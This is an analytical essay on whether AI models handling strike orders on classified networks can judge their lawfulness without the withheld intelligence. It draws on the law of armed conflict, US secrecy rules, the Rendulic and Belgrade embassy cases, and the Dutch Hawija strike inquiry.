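# Can an AI judge whether a military order is lawful when the intelligence behind it is withheld?

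## What is withheld from those who carry out an order?

Armed forces split the work of an attack among many people. Some gather intelligence, some choose targets, some give legal advice, and others fly the aircraft or launch the missile. Secrecy rules keep most of them from reading each other's files, so the people who carry out an order usually know far less about the target than the people who planned the attack. Soldiers have worked this way for generations, and AI models now do some of the work on the same secret networks and under the same rules. A *downstream AI* is a system that receives an order, or part of one, without the intelligence and reasoning that produced it. Whether it can tell a lawful order from an unlawful one depends first on what information it lacks.

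### One order and the file behind it

Take an invented order, which a planning staff sends to a drone unit:

> Target 417. Grid QX 4471 0926. Strike at 02:40 local time, 9 May. One 500-pound guided bomb. Authority: Commander, Joint Task Force.

The order is based on a file that the unit never sees. An informant has told a handler that an armed group assembles attack drones on the ground floor of a furniture workshop, and an intercepted phone call fits that account. A surveillance aircraft has watched the workshop for eleven nights. The workers go home by eight, and a family of five sleeps in the house on the other side of the east wall. An analyst has estimated that one bomb with a delayed fuse, dropped on the west end, will bring down the workshop and leave the house standing, with some risk of injury from flying glass. A military lawyer has advised that the strike is lawful as long as the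 drones are still there and nobody else has moved in next door.

The order does not include the source reports, the observation of civilians, the damage estimate or the legal advice. Together these contain the *legality-relevant facts*, which determine whether the strike is lawful. The broader *full context* is all the intelligence, legal advice and planning behind the order, in whichever secret files they are kept.

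### Three rules that run on facts

The law of armed conflict consists of the treaties and custom that govern the conduct of war. Its rules on attacks appear most fully in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of the three rules below as binding custom.

The first rule is distinction, which allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A building becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it in the circumstances at the time brings a definite military advantage. A furniture workshop is civilian property, so Target 417 is a lawful target only because of what goes on inside it, and only while that continues. A grid reference doesn't show what is going on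 inside or whether it is still going on.

Proportionality applies once the target has passed that test. The law forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no fixed ratio, so someone has to compare an estimate of the harm with an estimate of the advantage and judge whether the harm is excessive. The order for target 417 contains neither estimate, so a reader cannot make that judgment from the order.

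Precautions in attack are duties of care. Planners and commanders must do what is feasible to check that the target is what they think it is. They must choose weapons and methods that spare civilians where possible, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The time of the attack and the size of the bomb specified in the order may well result from such care, but they may also result from what happened to be available.

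The dependence on facts shows up best when the facts change and the order does not. Suppose the group moved its drones out on 6 May. The workshop is then an ordinary workshop, and a planner who knows of the move would break the rule of distinction by attacking it. Suppose instead that relatives have come for a wedding and nineteen people are asleep behind the east wall, or that a much smaller weapon was on hand and would have done the job. The first raises a serious question of proportionality and the second one of precautions. In every version the drone unit receives the same words. (How the law treats someone who acted on incomplete information is a separate matter, with its own standard.)

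A *manifestly unlawful order*, such as "Shoot the prisoners", is one whose illegality is obvious to an ordinary person from what it commands, even without the intelligence behind it. In 1956 Israeli border policemen had orders to shoot anyone found out of doors after a curfew. They shot villagers from Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work and had not heard about the curfew. The military court that tried the policemen compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying over it.

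Few orders are manifestly unlawful, and strike orders hardly ever are. An order to kill prisoners is, because no further fact could make them lawful targets. But a strike order names a place, and almost any place can be a lawful or unlawful target depending on its use. Even an order to bomb a hospital could be lawful, since a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to launch attacks and ignore a warning to stop. A commander who wanted to commit a crime would also have little reason to state it in the order. An AI that reliably refused every manifestly unlawful order would be useful, but it would still approve target 417 in all its versions.

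### How secrecy divides the file

Countries differ in the details, but the American system is the best documented and matters most for the AI deployments described below. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels of secrecy according to the harm a leak could do: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to see material up to a given level.

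Under the same order, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a *need-to-know* before seeing classified information. Need-to-know means that the person's task requires the information. A bomb technician with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to read Top Secret cables about trade talks.

Some secret information is also kept in *compartments*, which are open only to people admitted by name, whatever their general clearance. One kind is the special access program. Obama's order lets only a handful of senior officials create these programs, and only when a statute requires it or when the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. The number of people with access is supposed to stay "reasonably small". In the case of target 417, the informant's reports might be in one compartment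 and the intercepted call in another, so an analyst could see one without knowing that the other exists.

Originator control also restricts what recipients can do with information after it has been shared. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the rules in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. An agency can mark a report ORCON, and recipients then need its permission before they pass the report beyond their own organisation and a few defined offices. They also need its permission before they take any operational action based on the report. So the agency that runs the informant may have a say in whether anyone strikes the workshop, and a separate say in who learns why. The originator has three days to review a request for wider sharing, and should generally decide within seven. If a military operation depends on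 the answer, the limit is 24 hours. The strike on Target 417 could wait that long, unlike a strike on a moving car. When lives are in imminent danger, an emergency rule allows disclosure to people who would not otherwise qualify.

Allies face one more barrier, because ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013) requires agencies to mark their finished secret analysis for foreign release. NOFORN bars release to any foreigner, and REL TO permits release to listed countries. An allied crew in a coalition can therefore receive coordinates based on intelligence that its own government may not read. As a partial remedy, the directive requires agencies that restrict a report to separate its substance from its sources and methods where appropriate, for instance with a tearline, a line below which the text is safe for a wider readership. "Armed group assembles drones at this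 address" could go below the line, while details about the informant stay above it.

There are good reasons to withhold intelligence from the people who carry out an order. If the report on target 417 mentions a conversation that only three people heard, anyone who reads or steals it can work out who the informant is. Dividing the file also limits the damage from a leak, because a traitor or a stolen password exposes only one part. Officials also worry about *aggregation*, in which separate pieces of information reveal more together than any one does alone. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the items do not.

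The same order forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of the law, and it encourages people who hold a secret to challenge its classification in good faith. Both provisions are of limited help here, because only someone who already has access to the compartment can notice that a secret conceals a crime.

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, found in its 2004 report that the biggest obstacle to good analysis was resistance to sharing information. The National Security Agency had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the hijackers, in January 2000, but someone had to ask for it and no one did. In other cases, information was distributed only through a compartmented channel, or someone asked for it but could not have it. The commission faulted the need-to-know rule for assuming that officials can tell in advance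 who will need a piece of information. It also found that officials could be prosecuted for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little. It accepted that spies remained a real danger and wanted a better balance between secrecy and sharing, with reports separated from details of their sources when they were written.

The commissioners were writing about terrorism analysts, but their central point also applies to unlawful strikes. A pilot who knows that the old barracks is now a school will not object to an order that gives its coordinates without mentioning a barracks.

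No one knows how much of the withheld material needs protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) notes that the last usable government-wide count dates from 2017. That year officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify something and 49 million derivative ones, in which they carried an existing classification over into a new document. The institute campaigns for openness, so it could be expected to call overclassification "rampant", but the missing numbers are a problem for both sides.

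### From target list to strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) outlines American targeting in six steps, taken from Shashank Joshi of The Economist. (CENTCOM is the US command for the Middle East.) The table follows those steps and adds the unit that carries out the strike. The last two columns are inferred from the secrecy rules above and the nature of each job, and practice will vary between commands.

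| Step | Who does it | What they probably see | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for options | Commander | War aims, summaries of intelligence | A request |
| Build the target database and the no-strike list | Intelligence directorate | Source reports, images and intercepts, each analyst within certain compartments | An entry for each target: place, function, confidence |
| Match weapons to targets | "Weaponeer" | The entry, the building's structure, what stands nearby | Weapon, fuse, aim point, expected damage |
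| Advise on the law | Military lawyer | The assembled target file; raw reports only with admission to the compartment | Advice to the commander |
| Write the war plan | Plans directorate | Approved targets and priorities | The plan |
| Issue tasking orders | Operations staff | The plan | Coordinates, time, weapon, unit |
| Carry out the strike | Aircrew, missile crew or drone unit | The order and whatever their own sensors show | A report of the result |

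At each step, people pass on a conclusion without most of the grounds for it. By the time operations staff write the order, "two sources and eleven nights of video" has become a number on a list. The lawyer's advice can be no better than the file, which is somebody else's summary. If the crew carrying out the attack can see the target, they may notice children in the yard, and the duty to call off the attack then falls on them. A crew launching a cruise missile from hundreds of miles away cannot see the target, and neither can an AI that only works out routes or fuel.

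A strike in the Iranian town of Minab shows why the second step matters. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' school there. Defense One reports 175 deaths, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170, most of them students. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. The tasking order would have looked like any other, and no one could have learned about the fence from a set of coordinates. Nothing public suggests that secrecy caused the error. Defense One blames speed, arguing that the military now produces targets faster than its staff can check them.

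### Where the AI models sit

On May 1, 2026, the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to run commercial AI on its classified networks. The department's statement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW, the German broadcaster, counted seven. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) explains that the morning's press release listed seven companies and Oracle joined a few hours later.

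The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle Secret data, and Impact Level 7 networks, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The War Department says the purpose is "lawful operational use" and expects the models to help combine data, improve situational awareness and support troops' decisions.

Anthropic is not on the list, though its model Claude was the first of its kind on these networks. The company had refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models by September 2026. By then, military users of the main targeting system were working with ChatGPT and Grok.

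That system is Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a single map-based screen that pulls in drone video, satellite images, intercepts and documents. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the screen. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order the strike and watch the result. Language models, added later, let staff ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

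Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that one Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and that another said the system had helped US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, which leaves little time for anyone to request the intelligence file behind a strike. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that the system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. Planners at the top of the chain may therefore see more of the file in one place than they used to, but the orders they send down need not include any more of it.

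It is less clear what the language models themselves do. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays newspaper reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, ranked them, supplied coordinates, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Defense One reports that Claude did not recommend targets directly and served as an interface connecting other modules. Both accounts can be true if the newspapers were describing Maven as a whole, which seems the most likely reading. Department policy still required humans to select every target. The report of automated legal evaluation is the most relevant to target 417, but its worth depends on which facts the software reads before it gives an answer, and the report does not identify them. In July 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) similarly complained to the department about how little it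 tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

The Pentagon is also starting to use AI to help decide who may see what information. According to CSIS, Maven includes a language-model tool that helps staff apply the rules on releasing intelligence to allies. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot to manage classification with AI, as Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The memo behind the pilot attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures.

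A model on a Top Secret network cannot necessarily read everything on it. Obama's order grants access to persons who have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information, and a model cannot sign such an agreement. The order separately requires computer systems to keep unauthorised people out. The natural way to comply is to let a model retrieve only what its user may see, though technical limits on retrieval create other difficulties. A model helping an intelligence analyst might then have the informant's report. Another copy of the same model, asked by an operations officer to turn target 417 into a flight plan, would have a grid reference, a time, a type of bomb and the name of a command.

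## Whose knowledge counts in law when the facts are divided?

In a variation on the target 417 case, the informant tells the handler on 7 May that the group took its drones away the night before. The handler's agency puts the report in a compartment that nobody on the planning staff can access. The commander still believes the drones are there and lets the order stand, and on 9 May the bomb destroys an ordinary furniture workshop. The state that dropped it had held the correct information for two days. Whether anyone broke the law depends on whose knowledge counts, and the treaties only partly answer that question.

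### The general who expected an attack

In late 1944, as his army retreated from Finland, the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops remove the population of Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, and destroy houses, bridges, roads and ports so that Soviet forces would find nothing to use. The Soviets did not follow as far as he had feared. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him with other generals, and its judgment is reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949). The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show that the destruction had been unnecessary. They acquitted him on this charge because they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and an honest error of judgment in those conditions was not a crime. Rendulic knew that the Soviets had ships and land routes for an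 attack. He had just lost about half his army's strength to a recall, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. The same judgment contains a less famous ruling that matters just as much when the facts are divided. Some of the generals said they had not known about crimes in the territory they commanded. The tribunal held that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports sent to his headquarters, and that he must demand fuller reports if the ones he gets are inadequate. Reports to Wilhelm List's headquarters had described thousands of unlawful reprisal killings, and the judges held him responsible for failing to stop them.

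The commander who approved the strike on target 417 did not have the report because his own side kept it from him. His position differs from both Rendulic's and List's. Rendulic lacked information because of the weather and the enemy, while List had the reports in his own building.

The Rendulic rule comes from an acquittal that a team of historians, lawyers and ethicists doubts. Nobuo Hayashi presents their findings in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). Rendulic apparently thought some destruction necessary, but the plan to devastate the whole region came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi commissioner for Norway, and Hitler approved it. The tribunal took the general's account at face value. Hayashi nevertheless considers the rule firmly established today in a stricter form, which requires the mistake to be objectively reasonable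 as well as honest. Attackers who err because they failed to check the available information have acted unreasonably.

### What "available" can mean

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, treats this as a duty of effort, since nobody can guarantee the result. Attackers must use the most effective means reasonably available to them, seek more information when in doubt, and check again if time has passed since the decision. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, considers bombing on mere suspicion a violation in itself.

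The word "available" comes from what states declared when they joined the protocol. *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, collects their statements, which vary in wording. The last column below is an interpretation, since none of these statements mentions information that a state withholds from its own officers.

| Information that counts | States | Does the 7 May report count against the commander? |
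|---|---|---|
| "actually available" | Austria | No, he did not have it |
| "available to him" or "to them" | Germany, Australia, Italy, Netherlands | Probably not |
| "reasonably available to them" | United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand | Only if he could reasonably have got it |
| available, and "feasible" or "possible" to obtain | Belgium, Spain | Only if a request would have worked |

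These statements seem to have been meant mainly to rule out hindsight. Canada adds that nobody may judge a decision on information that came to light afterwards. That doesn't exclude the 7 May report, which existed two days before the strike.

On the narrowest reading, only what the decision-maker personally knew counts. This suits a criminal trial, where the prosecutor must prove what was in the mind of the accused. As a general rule, it would let a careless or cynical government avoid legal responsibility by restricting unwelcome reports to a classified compartment and having someone without access approve the strikes.

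A broader reading also counts information the decision-maker could have obtained by asking. The Belgian and Spanish statements and the Nuremberg ruling on inadequate reports support this reading. People can't request a report if its existence is secret, but the commander could have asked the intelligence agencies a general question, such as whether anything had changed at target 417 since the last check. If he never asked, he has a much weaker claim to have acted reasonably than if he asked and received a false all-clear.

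The broadest reading counts what the state as a whole knew. Quéguiner gives this reading some support. He thinks the duty to verify requires close attention to the "rapid circulation" of information about targets, which no single commander can arrange between agencies. He also holds everyone in the chain responsible for their part. Intelligence services answer for unreliable information, and planners answer for incompetent or negligent decisions made on good information. The handler and the commander act for the same state, which owes the duties in the protocol.

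Taken literally, though, this reading is too strict. A large government will often have some record that contradicts the case for a target, perhaps in a junior official's inbox. Treating every such strike as unlawful would turn a duty to make an effort into a duty to succeed. A more defensible test is whether the state had a reasonable system for getting such reports to the people who choose targets.

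The bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows how much the answers for individuals and for the state can differ. An American aircrew bombed the embassy believing it was a Yugoslav military procurement office. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found that an intelligence officer had located the office with a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions. None of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location, and nobody consulted anyone who might have known it. Late in the process, another intelligence officer began to suspect a mistake, but the warning never reached the managers who could have stopped the strike.

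The committee concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The United States nevertheless accepted full responsibility and agreed to pay $28 million to China and a further $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

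This is limited evidence of what the law requires, because governments often pay compensation without admitting a breach, the committee worked mostly from public documents, and the cause was carelessness more than secrecy. But the same division of responsibility makes sense for target 417. The commander probably committed no crime, while the state may well have broken its duty to verify, because one of its agencies knew the truth and had no working way to pass it on. The Netherlands faced a related problem after its 2015 strike on Hawija in Iraq.

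The state could also rely on the ratification statements, several of which define "feasible" as practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. Protecting an informant is a military consideration, so this definition might justify withholding the handler's report from the planners, but it would not easily justify failing to tell them to put the strike on hold.

### The people who plan and the people who fire

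The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. A separate paragraph of Article 57 sets out the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Quéguiner applies this second duty above all to the people who carry out attacks, since in modern war they are often not the people who planned them. If an aircrew sent to bomb a command centre sees a protective emblem on it, such as a red cross, they must hold off, report what they see and ask for confirmation. They may attack only if new information confirms that the target is military.

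Proportionality is harder for those carrying out an attack to judge. Some commentators argue that a pilot can't weigh the harm from one bomb against the advantage of a whole operation, and so should assume that the planners weighed them properly. Quéguiner agrees that this is difficult but rejects the conclusion. If a tank driver sees fleeing civilians shelter under the bridge he is about to destroy, he can't assume that the planners took those civilians into account.

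Some states have narrowed this duty. The United Kingdom's statement, published in *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998), limits the duty to people who have the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. France accepts only "normal precautions", based on the information available to the person making the decision.

In any version, this provision requires people to react to what they see. If the drone crew sees wedding guests filling the house next to target 417, they must stop the attack. But a dark workshop looks the same with or without drones inside, and the provision does not require the crew to find out whether any are there.

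It is less clear whether the full duty to verify applies to the operations officer who turns an approved target into a flight plan. This officer is planning in the ordinary sense of the word, but chose neither the target nor the weapon. Even if the full duty applies, little verification is feasible for someone without access to the intelligence file. A downstream AI would often be working for this officer.

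### Orders presumed lawful

A soldier who receives an order also starts from a legal presumption in its favour. In the United States, Maurer (2026) explains in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, the Manual for Courts-Martial allows a subordinate to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at his or her own peril. The exception is a "patently illegal" order, such as one that directs a crime. Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, cites a soldier who refused an anthrax vaccination, argued that the order was unlawful, and lost. The soldier received thirty days' confinement, a reduction to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge.

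As Maurer explains, the manual's tests for a lawful order mostly concern the authority of the person who gave it, its connection to military duty and the rights of the person who received it. The order to strike target 417 passes all of those tests whether or not there are drones in the workshop. Only the rule against ordering a crime or another breach of law concerns the target, and the recipient needs the withheld facts to apply that rule.

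A person who obeyed an unlawful order has a defence under American law, unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, the Nuremberg tribunal that acquitted Rendulic similarly said it would protect a subordinate who did not know that an order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

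Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows the same defence only if the accused was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States is not a party to the statute.

Article 33 covers people who did not know an order was unlawful, but the drone crew did not know the facts. Mistakes of fact fall under Article 32, which excludes responsibility if the mistake means the accused lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A crew that sincerely believes it is bombing a drone workshop does not intend to attack a civilian building, so a court might not need to consider Article 33. Hayashi argues that the court should accept only reasonable mistakes, so that nobody can escape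 liability by choosing not to look.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* applies similar ideas to everyday conduct. Service members must refuse orders that are clearly illegal or that they know to be illegal. They need not screen orders for doubtful legal points, and may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has also required commanders and other decision-makers to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates a military objective. A commander in doubt must therefore presume that the target is protected, while a crew in doubt may presume that the order to strike it is lawful. This is sensible if the commander has the facts, but in the case of target 417, the people with the 7 May report took no part in the decision.

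When soldiers doubt an order but lack the facts to judge it, American army doctrine, as Maurer quotes it, advises them to ask the person who gave the order for clarification, to seek legal advice if the question is complex, and otherwise to use their best judgment. According to Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Australian personnel must seek clarification of ambiguous orders and be willing to enquire into their legality, with allowance for rank, experience and emergencies. The American duty is mainly professional. Maurer points out that US military law has no criminally enforceable duty to disobey unlawful orders, and he wants Congress to add one and to encourage or require uncertain subordinates to ask for clarification.

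A drone crew with doubts about target 417 should therefore ask whether the information is still current. If the reply is only "yes, proceed", the law requires little more of them. In Maurer's experience, people obey partly because they trust that the officer giving the order has had legal advice. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying they would be "roadblocks". Changes like that can make the presumption that orders are lawful less accurate without reducing its legal force.

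### What people may rely on an AI for

These defences are irrelevant to an AI because no court can convict it. The International Criminal Court, for example, tries only natural persons. The presumption exists partly to spare soldiers punishment for honest mistakes. That reason doesn't apply when a model handles the order, but orders must still move quickly. The legal question is then what an officer or the state may conclude from the model's response.

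If a downstream AI turns target 417 into a flight plan without objecting, that tells the officer almost nothing about the target. The model would have done the same whether or not the workshop held drones, so it would be unreasonable to treat the lack of an objection as verification. Walker-Munro argues that personnel must be able to take reasonable steps to validate an AI system's output, and that a good record does not guarantee that the next answer will be correct.

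A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a scenario in which a coalition partner's model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94 and the Australian commander has ninety seconds to decide. The commander did not build the model and can't fully audit it. The author thinks the ordinary test of a reasonable commander still applies, but finds nothing in published Australian doctrine on how to meet it in this situation. Among other things, the author suggests a list of questions for the legal officer. The first is whether the unit can identify the target as lawful through its own verification, independently of the AI. A unit that has only the order for target 417 would have to answer no.

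Now suppose an AI has read the 7 May report. Hayashi leaves open what it means for information to be available to a decision-maker, "human or otherwise". The Nuremberg ruling on headquarters reports suggests part of an answer. If the commander's own system could have shown him the report, his position is much like that of a general with unread papers on his desk. If the system had the report but its access rules stopped it from telling him, the report was available to the state but not to him. It makes no difference if another copy of the same model had read the report at the intelligence agency, because copies do not share documents unless someone connects them.

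### Does linking the databases raise the standard of care?

AI arguably makes the law stricter, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the means they have. A check across several agencies once took days of telephone calls. If an AI can search all the agencies' files in a minute, more information is "reasonably available" to the planner, the check becomes feasible, and a planner who skips it has failed to take a precaution.

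The closest precedent is an older argument about precision-guided bombs. Quéguiner reports that most legal writers denied any duty to use the most accurate weapon available. He disagreed in part, arguing that states need not buy precision weapons but must use the ones they have where this is practically possible and would spare civilians. Critics objected that this would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner replied that a duty to do what is feasible already varies with each side's means, and that an army able to take more care should not be excused because its enemy can't. By the same reasoning, a state need not link its databases, but if it has linked them, it must use the link to check its targets. This analogy isn't settled law, since even the rule about bombs was a minority view.

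A search can also miss or misread a report, and a planner can overlook the one line that matters among so much material. More files don't help if they share an error. Before the Belgrade bombing, reviewers checked the target's coordinates against databases that were also wrong, and the ICTY committee called the process circular. These practical objections limit what a planner may conclude from a search that finds no problem, but they don't excuse the planner from searching. Lack of time is a better excuse when a target appears suddenly, but target 417 had been watched for eleven nights.

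A higher standard might also discourage states from linking their files at all. Critics of the duty to use precision bombs similarly predicted that it would discourage weapons development, and Quéguiner answered that armies want accuracy for military reasons anyway. That answer is less reassuring here, because a state could connect the files that help it find targets and leave out those that record civilian movements or past mistakes. It would gain most of the military benefit while keeping inconvenient facts "unavailable". The law could respond by treating the choice of which files to connect as part of the duty to take precautions, though states' existing statements don't address it.

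Access rules are the main limit on this argument. Linking databases does not give every user permission to read them, so the standard rises mainly for planners with broad access and for the officials who decide what the system may show to whom. If the planning staff's AI could have searched the handler's reports, not running that search after 6 May would be hard to defend. If a filter hid the 7 May report from the planning staff, the state would have to justify the filter or explain why the system did not at least warn them to stop and ask. The standard for the drone unit would not change, because its AI still had only the order.

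## What happened when human reviewers could not see the intelligence?

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group (ISIS) turned vehicles into bombs. Explosives stored inside blew up, flattening the surrounding industrial zone, destroying part of the nearest residential district and killing at least 70 civilians. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives a higher figure of at least 85. PAX had helped to interview more than 100 survivors.

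A Dutch officer had checked the plan against the law of armed conflict and Dutch rules and accepted it without access to most of the intelligence behind it. The Dutch public did not learn until 2019 whose aircraft had dropped the bombs. An official commission chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, then spent four years working out what each person had known. Its report, Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), is probably the fullest public account of a legal check by people who could not see the intelligence.

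### Who could see what

The American-led coalition against ISIS ran its air campaign from a command centre in Qatar and relied mostly on American intelligence. The United States shared the underlying reports with its partners in the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which does not include the Netherlands.

Each country in the coalition kept a veto over its own aircraft through a *red card holder*, an officer who can withdraw the country's forces from a proposed strike on legal or policy grounds. The Dutch red card holder was formally the commander of their detachment in Jordan, who delegated the job to two pilots at the command centre. The pilots could accept a strike themselves if the official estimate predicted damage to buildings but no civilian deaths. If it predicted any deaths, they had to refuse or consult the commander, who could take the question to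 The Hague.

American staff found a target, had the intelligence agencies vet it, chose the weapons and estimated the damage. The red card holders got a limited look at Five Eyes material only at the approval stage, when a country had to say whether it would fly the mission. How much they saw depended partly on goodwill. One of them told the Sorgdrager Commission that the Americans sometimes suggested he read something quietly in a corner, and that he could sometimes tell from their faces what they thought of a case. The Dutch also received tearlines, summaries that leave out sources and methods.

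The Dutch defence ministry would normally have stationed its legal adviser in Qatar, but because of the Five Eyes restrictions there, it chose the air base in Jordan. This put the adviser outside the targeting process, limited to helping with reports after each mission. The Americans partly lifted the restriction for allied lawyers in February 2015, and in May the Dutch decided to move their adviser. The adviser started in Qatar at the end of June, a few weeks after the Hawija strike.

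Nobody on the Dutch side in Qatar could assess the intelligence either. The Dutch military intelligence service had people who could judge the quality of a report, even a Five Eyes one, but it did not place an expert at the command centre until mid-2016. The senior Dutch representative at the American headquarters in Florida said he had a working agreement not to question any intelligence the allies showed him. The commission found no sign that anyone had taught the red card holders how to assess intelligence.

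### How the target passed every check

American analysts located the factory in December 2014 and watched it on and off until May. Sensors detected homemade explosives there about six times, the CIA confirmed the target from four human sources, and the warehouses had drive-through access, which suits a car-bomb workshop. But some of the evidence was thin. A later American investigation noted that 13 image scans between December and April had shown activity at the site only three times. Each detection of explosives rested on a few minutes of observation, and the documents the commission saw gave no quantities.

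The CIA added a comment to its approval noting a potential for collateral damage because of the "adjacent residential neighbourhood". The Sorgdrager Commission could not establish whether anyone took this into account when choosing the bombs, and the comment does not seem to have reached the Dutch. One red card holder said that nobody ever told them where a particular piece of information came from. He remembered an industrial area with no housing within a few hundred metres. But people also lived in the industrial zone, displaced families had moved in, and three residential districts half encircled it.

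The first plan used five 500-pound bombs, and the estimate of civilian deaths exceeded the coalition's limit of zero. Planners replaced them with one 500-pound bomb and five smaller precision bombs. The new estimate was one death by day (the site's guard) and none at night. That brought the strike within the red card holders' own authority.

The estimate of zero covered only people the bombs themselves might kill, although everyone knew there were explosives at the site. The American method of estimating damage leaves out secondary explosions, such as a weapons store blowing up, because nobody can predict them consistently. Under US doctrine, the commander must use experience and judgment to account for them. A reviewer who received only the estimate could easily think it covered everyone the strike might kill.

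The red card holders did use the information they had. The draft plan set the attack for 21:00, and they objected that people in Hawija would be outdoors then to escape the heat. One also recalled that worshippers might walk home from a mosque through the industrial zone. The American planner resisted because a later attack meant rescheduling a tanker aircraft, but moved the attack to about midnight. The commission credited the Dutch with acting carefully on this point. They could make this useful objection without secret intelligence because they knew the planned time and how people live in a hot country.

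The pilots knew even less. Their target package mentioned the explosives but did not show where the housing was. One pilot told the commission he had not known whether the whole area was industrial. They released the bombs from 8 to 16 kilometres away, too far to see people on the ground. The 500-pound bomb failed to explode. The first of the smaller bombs set off the stored explosives, which the coalition later estimated at more than 18,000 kilograms.

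### Would access have made a difference?

The commission's main conclusion was that the intelligence services themselves had missed the large quantity of explosives, so even a Dutch reviewer who had every American file would not have learned the amount.

An analyst who read the whole file would have seen that it described a bomb factory and several detections of explosives but gave no estimate of the amount. The analyst would also have seen a CIA comment about neighbours and a damage estimate that excluded secondary explosions. These details are unremarkable individually, but together they suggest an obvious question about how much explosive was in the building and what would happen if it all detonated.

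It is much less certain that asking would have stopped the strike. The American commander had far better access to the intelligence than the Dutch and still approved it. The commission concluded that he knowingly took a risk because car bombs built in places like this were killing many people, including civilians. More access gives a reviewer better grounds for refusing, but people who read the same file can still disagree about the risk.

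Denmark is the closest comparison. It was also outside the Five Eyes, but from the start of the campaign it sent a red card holder, a legal adviser and an intelligence officer to the command centre. A Danish officer at the Royal Danish Defence College told the Sorgdrager Commission that when the Danes refused missions, it was mostly because the intelligence officer judged that the intelligence was not good enough.

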